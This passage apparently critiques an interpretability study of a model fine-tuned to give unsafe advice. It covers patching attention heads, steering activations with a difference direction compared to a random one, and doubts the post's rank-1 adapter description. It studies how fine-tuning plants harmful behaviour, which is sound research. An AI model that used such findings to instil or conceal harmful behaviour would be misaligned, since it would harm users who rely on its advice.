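The experiment did not include patching the fine-tuned heads into the base model, so it does not test whether they are enough to cause the bad advice. Another test added a single direction, taken from the difference between the two models, to the base model's activations. Safe answers fell from 14 to 9 out of 15, but adding a random direction of the same size also lowered the number, to 12.

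The post describes the adapter as a rank-1 change to the W_down matrices of the feed-forward layers. If that is correct, the 17 heads have exactly the same weights in both models, and patching them works only because they pass on changes made elsewhere. This description is doubtful, though, because the search ranked parts by how much the adapter had changed them, and untouched heads are unlikely to have made the top 200. Either way, the heads the adapter changed most were not the ones that mattered most for the behaviour. Across the tested components, the two rankings had a slightly negative correlation (−0.167).
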